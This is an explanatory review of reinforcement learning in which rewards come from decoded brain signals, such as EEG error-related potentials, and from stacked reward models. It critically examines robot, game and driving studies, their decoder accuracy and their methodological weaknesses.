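# Stacked learned models between human judgment and the policy being trained

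## From a human reaction to a reward: the models in between

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number comes back that rates the action, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that higher numbers become more likely. The number is the reward. The rule for choosing actions is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

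$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and so on. Only the next reward matters when the discount factor $\gamma$ is near 0, but distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones when $\gamma$ is near 1.

A programmer can write the reward for a board game in a line or two, but nobody can do that for a helpful answer, or for a robot arm that steers around a wine glass in a way its owner finds comfortable. Developers therefore base the reward on people's ratings. Training can run to hundreds of thousands of trial actions, far more than anyone will rate, so developers also train a model to predict the ratings.

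Some methods put another learned model before the reward model. Instead of asking the person for a rating, they use sensors to record a raw signal, such as voltage on the scalp or blood flow in the brain, and a trained decoder guesses from it what the person thought of the action. The reward model then learns from the decoder's guesses, and the policy trains against the reward model. Two or more learned models in series between the person and the policy form a stack. A language model that reads a written principle and labels answers in place of a human rater has the same position in the stack as the decoder.

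### The ordinary case: one learned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the usual recipe for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. In the third step, which can run without a person present, they sample new outputs, score each with the reward model, and update the policy to raise the score.

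The preferences are usually comparisons. Two raters who would give an answer different marks out of ten may still agree that it beats the alternative. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ gives

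$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $r$ is the score the reward model learns. Equal scores give each output an even chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen output and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen output scores 2 higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so training pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

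The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It also says that real labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the rater's expertise, and disagreement about values, as well as preference. Bradley–Terry doesn't model these influences separately, but treats every label as a noisy choice between two strengths. If a decoder supplied the label, its mistakes affect the fit in the same way as a person's.

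In robotics the compared items are often whole movements. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the score of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps:

$$P(\tau^{(1)} \succ \tau^{(2)}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^{(1)}_t,a^{(1)}_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^{(1)}_t,a^{(1)}_t)+\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^{(2)}_t,a^{(2)}_t)}.$$

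A single comparison constrains only the two reward sums, so the reward model has to infer from many overlapping pairs which step made a movement clumsy.

### How far a policy has moved

A reward model is most trustworthy on outputs that resemble the ones people compared. Optimization moves the policy away from those, so developers track the movement, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

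$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on actions that were improbable under $\pi_0$. If the starting policy chose between two actions at 50/50 and the trained one chooses at 90/10, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on their order. A common training objective maximizes the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_0$.

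The same formula can grade a single action. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded blood flow in the front of the brain while people watched or steered agents in simple games and a robot task. They wanted a continuous measure of how bad each move was. Because a game can have several good lines of play, they compared each move with ten near-optimal policies and averaged the results. If all the probability is placed on the move made, the divergence from one such policy reduces to $-\log$ of the probability that policy gives the move, which is 0.7 for a move it would make half the time and 4.6 for one it would make once in a hundred. They then trained models to predict this measure from the blood-flow signal, but have not yet trained a policy on the predictions.

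### From a brain response to a policy update

Two lines of research lead to stacked rewards. The first is learning a reward from human preferences. Its statistics date from 1952, when Bradley and Terry published their model, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is the founding paper of the modern method. ChatGPT then made the method famous, and Lambert now treats it as one component of a longer post-training process. The second line comes from engineers of brain-machine interfaces, who worked with the error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response that follows a perceived mistake and shows up in scalp recordings (EEG) within about a second. By the time Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán reviewed the field in *Errare machinale est* (2014), researchers had been trying for more than a decade to correct or adapt machines with this response. Recent papers explicitly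 present such signals as a form of human feedback for reinforcement learning.

*Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) is still the clearest example of the complete path from brain to policy. Twelve able-bodied volunteers sat two metres from a real robot arm that pointed at 13 positions, spaced 15 cm apart, on a transparent panel. Each move took the arm one position left, right, up or down. The volunteer knew which position was the target, but the arm's controller did not and began by moving at random.

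Suppose the arm moves away from the target. The volunteer sees the mistake and an ErrP follows. Software cuts out the stretch of EEG from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the movement began and passes it to a decoder, which the experimenters had calibrated on about 350 earlier movements watched by the same person. The decoder outputs "error" or "correct", and in this experiment it was right about 74% of the time. "Error" becomes a reward of −1, "correct" a reward of +1. The controller keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ with one value for each move from each position, and updates the entry for the move it has just made:

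$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

This is Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Here $s'$ is the new position, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1, and $\gamma$ was 0.4. All entries start at zero, so one decoded error lowers the entry to −0.1. If the arm later repeats the bad move and the decoder misses the error, the entry rises to about +0.01 (assuming the best entry at the next position is still zero), so one miss cancels one correct detection. The table works as a running tally of the decoder's outputs, and the policy picks the move with the best tally, apart from some deliberate random exploration.

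A tally can still work when the decoder makes many errors. If the decoder errs 26% of the time on good and bad moves alike, a good move still earns +0.48 on average and a bad one −0.48. The controller learned where to go only from the decoder's output. In runs of 100 moves, the arm reached its target 12.75 times on average, compared with 2.32 for random movement, and by the end it needed about twice the minimum number of moves. With targets not used in calibration, and without retraining the decoder, the arm reached its target 12.54 times on average.

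### Three wirings

Iturrate and colleagues used the decoder's output as the reward itself. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, did the same with a robot that learned which action to perform for which human gesture. In a common variant, the designer adds the decoded term to a hand-written task reward. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm this way, and Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, put an adjustable weight on the decoded term. Both teams used EEG recorded earlier from twelve people watching a robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm as it trained. Strictly speaking, this setup is not yet a stack, because the decoder is the only learned model between the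 person and the policy. It takes the place of the reward model, and its input is far noisier than a click.

The stack is complete when the decoder's output becomes training data for a separate reward model. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) had people watch a robotic arm move past an obstacle such as a wine glass. Each path was weighted by one minus the decoded probability of an error. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behavior, then fitted a map of the preferred regions around the obstacle, which determined the next path. The second model can score paths that nobody has watched and reduce the effect of an odd reading, but it also preserves any consistent mistakes the decoder makes, even after recording ends.

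The decoder can also stay out of the final objective. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on decoded labels to predict which moves a watcher would approve of in a simulated navigation task. That network steered the robot in most of the early training episodes, and its share fell to zero by the halfway point. The reward was hand-written throughout: +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision, and −1 for any other step. The two learned models, the decoder and the network, served only to get the robot to the goal often enough for it to learn from this sparse reward. A bad decoder therefore mostly slows training or makes it fail, rather than giving the robot a wrong goal. The guidance was useless for two of the seven participants, whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time.

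Some systems estimate a person's approval without using it to train a policy. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show a person a generated image, estimate their satisfaction from EEG, and have a language model rewrite the prompt if the estimate falls below 50%. The generating models' weights don't change, so a decoding error affects only one image.

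### Why anyone accepts the extra model

A decoder adds errors that a button would not, but its defenders argue that buttons have drawbacks too. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues call continuous explicit feedback "very demanding and tiresome", and Kim, Shin and Lee add that pressing buttons or labeling preferences interrupts the interaction the robot is supposed to learn from. The raters for surgical robots would be physicians, and *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of robot-assisted laparoscopic training, points out that labeling would add to their already heavy workload. Implicit feedback, meaning reactions that people produce anyway, requires no deliberate response. Poole and Lee reserve that term for social cues such as facial expressions and call biological signals "intrinsic", though most of the robotics papers use "implicit" for both.

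The timing of error-related potentials (ErrPs) is a better argument for using them than their convenience. An ErrP follows a particular action within a second, so it indicates which step went wrong. When a person compares two whole movements instead, that step has to be inferred.

The case that decoded labels save time and money is weaker than it looks. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* estimates that 5,000 explicit labels take roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Akinola and colleagues got about 1,000 decoded labels from a 25-minute session, which is more than twice the hourly rate. But they first spent 20 minutes collecting calibration data from each person, and even the five usable decoders were right only 60% to 67% of the time. The two kinds of label are not directly comparable, but the saving is doubtful for someone who can press a key.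 Watching also takes effort. When Iturrate and colleagues had a separate group of nine people rate the workload of their tasks, the real robot arm averaged 47 on a scale that runs to 100.

The strongest reason to build these systems is to help people who cannot press a key. Poole and Lee trace much of brain-computer interface research to conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and locked-in syndrome, in which a person may have clear preferences and almost no means of expressing them. For such a user, the alternative to a noisy decoder may be no feedback at all, so a decoder that is right 70% of the time may be more useful to them than to someone who can press a key. This use has had the least testing. Iturrate and colleagues and Batzianoulis and colleagues worked with able-bodied volunteers, and Zhang and colleagues, who give ALS as their motive, tested ten healthy participants.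 The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 studies that met its criteria, all done in laboratories.

One exception is the hand-rehabilitation system that Roset and colleagues describe in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a study that included people with spinal cord injury. One model decoded the intended hand movement, and an error-related potential (ErrP) decoder supplied the feedback that trained it. The ErrP decoder was right 64.2% of the time for the injured participants and 68.8% for the controls. Over four sessions on different days, the movement model's accuracy rose from chance toward that of the ErrP decoder.

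## Decoding approval and error from brain signals

A reward decoded from brain signals can only be as good as its decoder. Most of these decoders have learned to distinguish recordings made after one kind of event from recordings made after another, which is a narrower task than detecting approval.

### From scalp voltage to a probability

In *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) seated people in front of a small humanoid robot and a computer screen. A white square appeared on the left, right or top of the screen. The participant pressed the matching arrow key, and the robot then turned its head toward the square or away from it. Turning away should produce an error-related potential (ErrP) in the participant's EEG.

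Ehrlich and Cheng used a cap of electrodes to measure the voltage on the scalp 1,000 times a second. Blinks, muscle activity and mains electricity also affect such a recording, so they cleaned it first. They kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, which removes slow drifts and mains hum. They tracked eye movements with three electrodes on the face and subtracted the effect of those movements from the other electrodes' signals. They then subtracted the average signal over all electrodes from each one.

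The experimenters then cut out a stretch of signal after each robot action, using a light sensor to record exactly when the robot's head began to move. Averaged over hundreds of trials, the difference between the signals for wrong and right turns shows a dip after about 200 milliseconds, a peak after about 300, and another rise around 500. This pattern almost disappears in single trials, which are what a decoder has to judge. At the electrode on the crown of the person's head, whether a turn was right or wrong explained at most 4% of the variation in voltage.

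A classifier then combines many such weak clues. Ehrlich and Cheng averaged the voltage in nine overlapping time slots at 27 electrodes, which gave 243 numbers per trial. Their classifier, a linear discriminant, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and answers "error" or "correct" according to the sign of the sum. Newer work often uses EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis at Korea University, fed it two-second windows at 256 samples a second, so each input was a grid with one row per electrode and 512 columns. The network's first filters run along the time axis and pick out particular frequencies. Later ones combine electrodes into spatial patterns. The last layer produces a score $z_1$ for "error" and a score $z_0$ for "correct",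 and converts them into a probability of error:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the true label. A window labeled "error" adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave that label $p = 0.9$, and 2.30 if it gave it $p = 0.1$. So $p$ is an estimate of how likely a window is to be labeled "error", and its meaning depends on who applied that label and why.

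### Where the labels come from

In the robot-head experiment, a program randomly made the head turn the wrong way in 20% of trials in half of the blocks and 50% in the other half, and labeled those recordings as errors. Nobody asked the participants to judge the turns. This task didn't require it, because a head that turns left when the square is on the right is wrong by anyone's standard. But a decoder trained on these labels estimates the probability that the program inserted an error, whereas a person may be uncomfortable with a robot arm passing close to a wine glass even though the arm has broken no explicit rule.

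Error labels are less reliable in less controlled tasks. Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, used an obstacle game modeled on Flappy Bird and labeled a window as an error when the player hit something. A player who saw the collision coming may have produced the brain response before the label began, and mistakes that the player noticed but that didn't cause a collision got no label. Players were immune to obstacles for a second after each crash, and Poole and Lee left collisions in that period unlabeled because they could not tell whether people would perceive them as errors.

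One remedy is to check the rule against what the person reports. Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, fitted eight people with a motorized arm brace that occasionally pushed the arm the wrong way for a quarter of a second. Participants pressed a button when they felt this happen, and the researchers discarded every trial in which the button presses didn't match the program. Participants noticed 471 of the 480 errors. The button presses show that they noticed an error, but not how much they minded it.

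*Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke et al., 2025) is the clearest exception to rule-based labeling because it trained each person's decoder on that person's own ratings of how realistic a virtual object felt.

The robot-head recordings, which Kim's thesis reuses, have another complication. About 330 milliseconds after the head began to turn, a frame appeared around the square, green if the turn was correct and red if it was wrong. Because the color always matched the label, a decoder with a two-second window could score well partly by picking up the brain's response to red and green. The frame can't explain everything, since Ehrlich and Cheng found the strongest separation at about 260 milliseconds, before it appeared. How much it adds to the accuracy of Kim's network is unknown.

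### Surprise, rarity and attention

Even with perfect labels, an ErrP would be an ambiguous sign of disapproval. Poole and Lee list several influences on its size and timing. The later positive peak grows with conscious awareness of the error. The early negative peak is stronger when people act themselves than when they watch someone else. Unpredictable errors delay the response, and fatigue and wandering attention also change the recording. Ehrlich and Cheng note that the late rise in their data resembles the response to ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, which suggests a reaction to something out of place rather than to something disliked.

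Errors are also usually the rarer event in these experiments. They made up 20% of actions in Poole and Lee's simpler game and about the same share in Kim and Kirchner's brace experiment. A decoder trained on such data cannot distinguish wrong actions from unusual ones. The watcher's surprise when a robot finds a better but unfamiliar route could come out as a penalty, and the penalty for a bad habit could fade as the watcher comes to expect it. A watcher who has stopped paying attention may produce no error response, which the decoder would convert into a good score.

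These effects are possible but have not been measured. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results extend to robot actions that are correct but badly timed, or whose correctness depends on how the watcher interprets them. A designer would most want human feedback in these cases, because no one can write a rule for judging them.

### Why accuracy runs from near chance to 97%

The best evidence on why decoders differ so much comes from a control condition in Ehrlich and Cheng's study. The same eleven people did the same task with the same keys and timing, but a cursor moved toward or away from the square instead of the robot turning its head. Decoders built for each person were right 90.6% of the time with the cursor and 69.0% with the robot. Accuracy was lower with the robot for every participant, and close to chance for one. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that a turning head is harder to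 take in at a glance than a moving cursor. A person who was easy to decode in one condition was not reliably easy to decode in the other.

In a study with nine participants and only four electrodes, Poole and Lee found that errors were easier to decode when people played a game themselves than when they watched a program play it. Participants always watched first, so practice may account for some of the difference. The difference is a problem for training autonomous robots, because the human only watches.

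Kim and Kirchner's arm brace experiment had the highest balanced accuracy, averaging 97.5% and ranging from 93.4% to 99.8% across participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct actions recognized. Participants felt the error as a sudden physical jolt that correct movements lacked, so the decoder may have been detecting the jolt as much as any judgment about it.

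The button press may also have helped the decoder, since it came about 0.75 seconds after the error, inside the one-second window. Kim and Kirchner tested this on two people. One person's brain signals were just as easy to decode on a day without the button. For the other, a decoder trained on quick presses caught every error when there was no press, but only 53% of errors when the person deliberately waited several seconds before pressing.

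Accuracy can also overstate how well a decoder detects errors. Errors made up about 35% of trials in the robot-head study, so a decoder that labeled every action correct would be right 65% of the time. When Ehrlich and Cheng trained decoders on the cursor and applied them to the robot, accuracy was 68.3%, almost the same as for decoders trained on the robot. But the transferred decoders caught only 35% of the errors, while those trained on the robot caught 66%. Used as a source of reward, the transferred decoders would have treated about two in three bad actions as good. Ehrlich and Cheng recommend against reusing a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it.

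### Two simulated arms rewarded by decoded EEG

Two 2025 studies from Korea University nevertheless used the output of decoders trained on these head-turn recordings to reward a simulated robot arm.

In Kim's thesis, the arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The neural reward was

$$r_{\text{neural}} = 1 - p,$$

so an action that the decoder considered certainly fine earned 1 and a certain error earned 0. Kim added this, multiplied by a weight, to a sparse reward that paid for success and penalized collisions. One comparison arm received only the sparse reward. Another received a dense, hand-designed reward that also paid for staying near an ideal path. Training lasted 150,000 steps, and Kim repeated it with five random seeds for each of 12 participants' data. (Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 13 people and analyzed 11; the thesis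 has no explanation for the difference.)

In the last third of training, the arm with the neural reward succeeded in 0.39 of attempts, the one with the hand-designed reward in 0.54, and the one with the sparse reward in 0.00. Kim calls the first two comparable. Their spreads are ±0.39 and ±0.45, about as wide as they can be for a rate between 0 and 1, so many runs probably ended in near-total success or near-total failure. The averages don't show whether the neural reward was as good as the hand-designed one or worse.

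Kim attributes the arm's less direct paths to human preferences for keeping clear of obstacles. But the evaluation measured success, collisions and closeness to a predefined path, and nobody asked people which movements they preferred. Path efficiency was 0.59 with the neural reward, about the same as the 0.60 for the arm that never completed the task.

Kim, Shin and Jang used a similar cluttered table, trained for 250,000 steps, and centered the reward so that an undecided decoder adds nothing:

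$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p).$$

They varied the weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and found the highest success rate at 0.3. At 0.5, the arm did worse than with no neural reward. In a thesis, Kim tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found the opposite trend, with the largest weight working best.

| Weight on the neural reward | Success rate in Kim, Shin and Jang | Result in Kim's thesis |
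|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | Poor return |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | Limited progress |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | Not tried |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | Not tried |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | Moderate gain |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | Not tried |
| 0.7 | Not tried | Highest return |

Kim, Shin and Jang attribute the drop at high weights to amplified decoder noise making the arm too cautious. They cite the low number of collisions at a weight of 0.5, which averaged 1.86 against 2.54 without neural reward. This is very thin support, because the spread on the 1.86 is ±15.17 and an arm that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit things.

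It's hard to tell which trend, if either, is real. The studies differ in length of training and in the reward formula, whose constant term can change what a policy learns. The thesis reports returns but no success rates for its weight comparison. It also gives 0.1 as the default weight, which suggests that the 0.39 came from the same setting it later describes as giving limited progress. In the other study, if the spreads are standard deviations, the gap between 0.37 and 0.22 would need about 60 independent runs per setting to reach twice its standard error. Kim, Shin and Jang don't state how many runs they used.

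### How a recorded head turn became a verdict on an arm

Nobody watched either arm as it trained, so the results depend on how the software chose which old recording to play after each movement.

Kim describes a "streaming ring buffer", a rolling store of recent data, that fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder. Kim, Shin and Lee use the same wording in an earlier version of the work from July 2025, and say the purpose was to simulate a stream of human feedback. Kim, Shin and Jang write that the recordings were "streamed sequentially" and that the resulting evaluations were "temporally aligned". None of the three texts includes a rule that links a recording to what the arm had just done.

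The gap can be filled in two ways, which lead to very different conclusions. Perhaps the simulator judged each movement by a rule, such as whether the gripper was getting too close to the cereal box, and then played a recording of a wrong or a right head turn to match. In that case the programmer's rule supplied the information about which movements were good or bad, and the EEG contributed realistic noise. The result would still be useful, because it would show that an arm can learn from a signal with a real decoder's error rate. But the fair comparison would be the same rule without the noise, and beating a sparse reward would be unsurprising.

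Alternatively, the recordings may have played in their original order, whatever the arm did. In that case, the neural reward didn't depend on the arm's behavior, and the arm couldn't have learned from it which movements were better. Any improvement over the sparse reward would need another explanation, such as luck or a side effect of random rewards on exploration.

On either reading, the experiments don't prove that a person watching this arm would produce ErrPs that a head-turn decoder could recognize, or that the arm learned anyone's preferences about obstacles. Kim reports decoder accuracies mostly between 70% and 90%, but these were measured on head turns.

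This is far from live use, given the scale of the training. Each participant in the original study contributed about 500 robot trials. A run of 250,000 steps, with one decoded window per step, would use each recording about 500 times. A live watcher would need 139 hours to produce that many separate two-second windows, which is one reason Akinola and colleagues trained a second network to stand in for the watcher.

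### Decoded and explicit ratings in live use

Gehrke and colleagues tested a decoded reward on people who were reacting to the system as it learned. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset, a vibrating glove and 64 electrodes, and moved virtual objects. When they grasped an object, it turned red, and some settings added a sound, a vibration or both. For the first 140 trials, they used a slider to rate how consistent the experience felt with the real world. The researchers split each person's ratings at the median and trained a decoder to tell the high-rated trials from the low-rated ones.

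A simple learning program then picked the setting for each new trial. In one session its reward was the slider rating, and in another it was the decoder's output, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The program stopped once it had picked the same setting five times in a row. The correct setting was the one the person had rated highest in the first 140 trials.

The program found the right setting for three of the eight people who completed both sessions when it used explicit ratings, and for two when it used decoded ratings. Choosing among the four settings at random would also find the right one for two of the eight, on average.

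The decoder was right about 70% of the time in cross-validation. Gehrke and colleagues emphasize its F1 score of 0.8, which combines how many of one class a decoder finds with how often it is right when it reports that class. The median split was meant to produce two classes of equal size, but equal classes cannot yield an F1 score that high at 70% accuracy. One class was therefore probably larger than the other, which would make 70% less impressive.

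Still, a weak decoder can't be the main explanation, because the program did nearly as badly when people told it directly what they felt. Their ratings didn't clearly separate the settings. Only one pair, vibration and sound, differed reliably, and ratings for two of the four settings rose gradually during the session. Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm learned from live feedback with a decoder that was only slightly more accurate, but each of its moves was clearly right or wrong, and each run had 100 moves. Several of the haptics runs stopped after about 25 to 30 trials, which Gehrke and colleagues consider a likely cause of the program's erratic choices.

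## Training a second model on decoded labels

A decoder works only while someone wears the electrodes. A second model learns from the decoder's labels which actions people tend to object to. It needs only the situation and the action as input, so it can keep working after the recording ends.

### A network that guides exploration

In the navigation study by Akinola and colleagues, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a fixed goal in an 11 by 12 metre space filled with obstacles. At each step it could drive 30 cm forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. The best route took 17 to 19 steps. A robot that moves at random almost never reaches the goal, so a reward for arriving gives it very little to learn from.

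The decoder, a smaller version of EEGNet, learned from about 600 actions of a randomly moving robot, which acted every 1.5 seconds while the participant watched. A shortest-path algorithm labeled every action that differed from the best one as an error. This standard is strict, since a participant may see nothing wrong with a turn that adds one step to the robot's path. Test accuracy ranged from 55% to 75% across participants.

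A second network then learned from the roughly 1,000 labels the decoder produced in the live session. It had 13 inputs (ten laser distances, two numbers for the goal's position and one for the robot's heading), 16 hidden units and one output per action, with only 275 adjustable weights in total. Each output estimated the chance that the watcher would approve of that action. Each decoded label changed only the estimate for the action the robot had just taken. The robot always chose the action with the highest estimate, so most labels came from places where the network's own choices had led the robot.

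Reinforcement learning began after the participant had left. At the start, the network steered the robot in 80% of episodes, and the policy learned from those episodes. Because the reward was hand-written, the policy could outperform the network.

The guidance failed only for the two participants whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. The robot learned to reach the goal with the other five, whose decoders were right at least 60% of the time, and it gained most from the two with the most accurate decoders. These results don't establish a sharp accuracy threshold. If the accuracies come from the five-minute test session, each rests on about 200 actions and has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 57% from 60%.

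Simulated runs give some independent support. Akinola and colleagues replaced the participant with a program that knew the best action and gave the right label 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. They report that guidance became effective at 60%, and from that level up the robot did about as well as one with a hand-designed reward for approaching and facing the goal. Labels this poor can be enough because the network averages over many of them (see the next section). However, the program made its mistakes at random, while a real decoder may repeatedly misread the same kind of action.

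### A value function fitted to decoded labels

Akinola and colleagues kept decoded labels out of the reward, but *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used them there temporarily. Five people watched a program play three grid games: Wobble, where a cursor moves along a line to a target; Catch, where a cart catches a falling egg; and Maze.

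The correct move in Catch is obvious, so the researchers could label errors there without help. They trained decoders on Catch and applied them to Maze without retraining. The area under the curve (AUC) averaged 0.81. AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is chance. Decoders trained on Maze itself reached 0.89, and those trained on Wobble reached only 0.69.

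An AUC of 0.81 looks much better than the cursor-to-robot result in Ehrlich and Cheng's study, where decoders missed about two errors in three. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because AUC measures only how well a decoder ranks moves. A decoder can rank them well even when its cutoff between "error" and "correct" is badly placed for the new task. The three games are also more alike than a cursor and a robot's turning head.

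The simplest way to use the decoder was to subtract a penalty from the reward after every decoded error. This sped up learning, but someone had to watch every step, about 2,070 of them per participant. Xu and colleagues therefore showed each person 20 sample games before training and fitted a value function $Q_h(s,a)$ to the decoded labels. It estimates how good the watcher considers move $a$ in position $s$. They assumed that the watcher would choose moves with probability

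$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_h(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where a small $\alpha$ means that the watcher nearly always picks the best move. Fitting raises this probability for moves that the decoder labeled correct and lowers it for moves labeled as errors. Xu and colleagues describe this as maximum likelihood, but the objective they print adds up the probabilities themselves and not their logarithms. With noisy labels, the distinction matters. The logarithmic loss grows without limit when a confident model meets a contrary label, whereas in the printed version a single wrong label can never cost more than 1.

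The next step turns values into rewards. In reinforcement learning, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. Subtracting the second part from the whole leaves the reward:

$$r_a(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) + t(s) - \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q_h(s',a') + t(s')\right].$$

The extra function $t$ is a correction that depends only on the position. Twenty games don't cover the whole maze, so the fitted values can jump arbitrarily between neighboring positions. Xu and colleagues fitted $t$ partly on random moves, which needed no human labels, to keep the resulting rewards small. Because $t$ adds the same amount to every move in a position, it doesn't change which move has the highest value.

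During training, the program received the game's own reward plus $3e^{-n/80}\,r_a$, where $n$ is the number of episodes so far. The weight on $r_a$, the decoded part, starts at 3 and falls to 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.02 after 400. By then the reward depends almost entirely on winning the maze, so here too the decoded labels mainly affect how the program explores at first.

The program learned to win consistently 2.25 times as fast as it did without feedback, and the number of labels fell from about 2,070 per person to 506. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler neural network trained directly on the error labels, using data from two participants whose decoders were right 71% and 78% of the time. For both participants, the program learned faster with the value function than with this network. Learning slowed when they removed $t$, and again when they kept the weight on the decoded reward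 constant. Two people is a small sample for a claim of robustness, though each curve averages ten training runs.

Their analysis of the maze recordings is more worrying for anyone training a second model. Decoders detected 77% of the errors in which the program moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it failed to move at all. Accuracy also varied more among wrong moves than among right ones. Consistent misses like these carry over into the second model, and more labels from the same decoder won't correct them.

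Xu and colleagues argue that decoded labels are nonetheless better than button presses. They had online workers label maze moves with two keys at the same pace of one move every 1.5 seconds. The workers caught 53% of the wrong moves and confirmed 74% of the right ones, even after the researchers excluded anyone who responded to fewer than half the moves. The decoders averaged 73% and 70%. But this compares anonymous workers, a quarter of whom had barely responded, with volunteers in a laboratory. Most of the workers also said they would need more time, between 1.5 and 3 seconds per move or longer. It would have been fairer to compare both kinds of label from the same people.

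### Predicting the brain response from the road

The second model can also learn to predict the brain response itself. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver had to closely follow a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The recordings show a positive peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the braking began. This peak, known as the P3, typically follows surprising or demanding events.

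Zhuang and colleagues labeled each recorded response "high" if the smoothed signal swung by more than 1.7 microvolts and "low" otherwise. They chose this threshold partly because it split the data in half. They then trained a small image network to predict the label from a few successive frames of the road scene, and it was right 82% of the time. Because a threshold replaces the decoder, the image network is the only learned model in the chain that ends in the reward. Its training labels reflect only the size of a voltage swing, and nobody asked the drivers whether anything had gone wrong.

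The policy controlled the accelerator and brake. Its reward at each step was

$$r = -\hat y(s) - 100\,c - \omega\, i + \delta\, r_{\text{gap}}(s),$$

where $\hat y(s)$ is the predicted probability of a high response, $c$ is 1 after a collision, $i$ is 1 when the car is standing still, and $\omega$ and $\delta$ are weights. The gap term rewards a distance of one to two seconds behind the car ahead: a gap of 1.5 seconds earns 1.5, and a gap of half a second costs 2. The brain term can cost at most 1 per step. It makes a scene that would startle a driver slightly expensive, on top of hand-written rules that already discourage tailgating and crashing.

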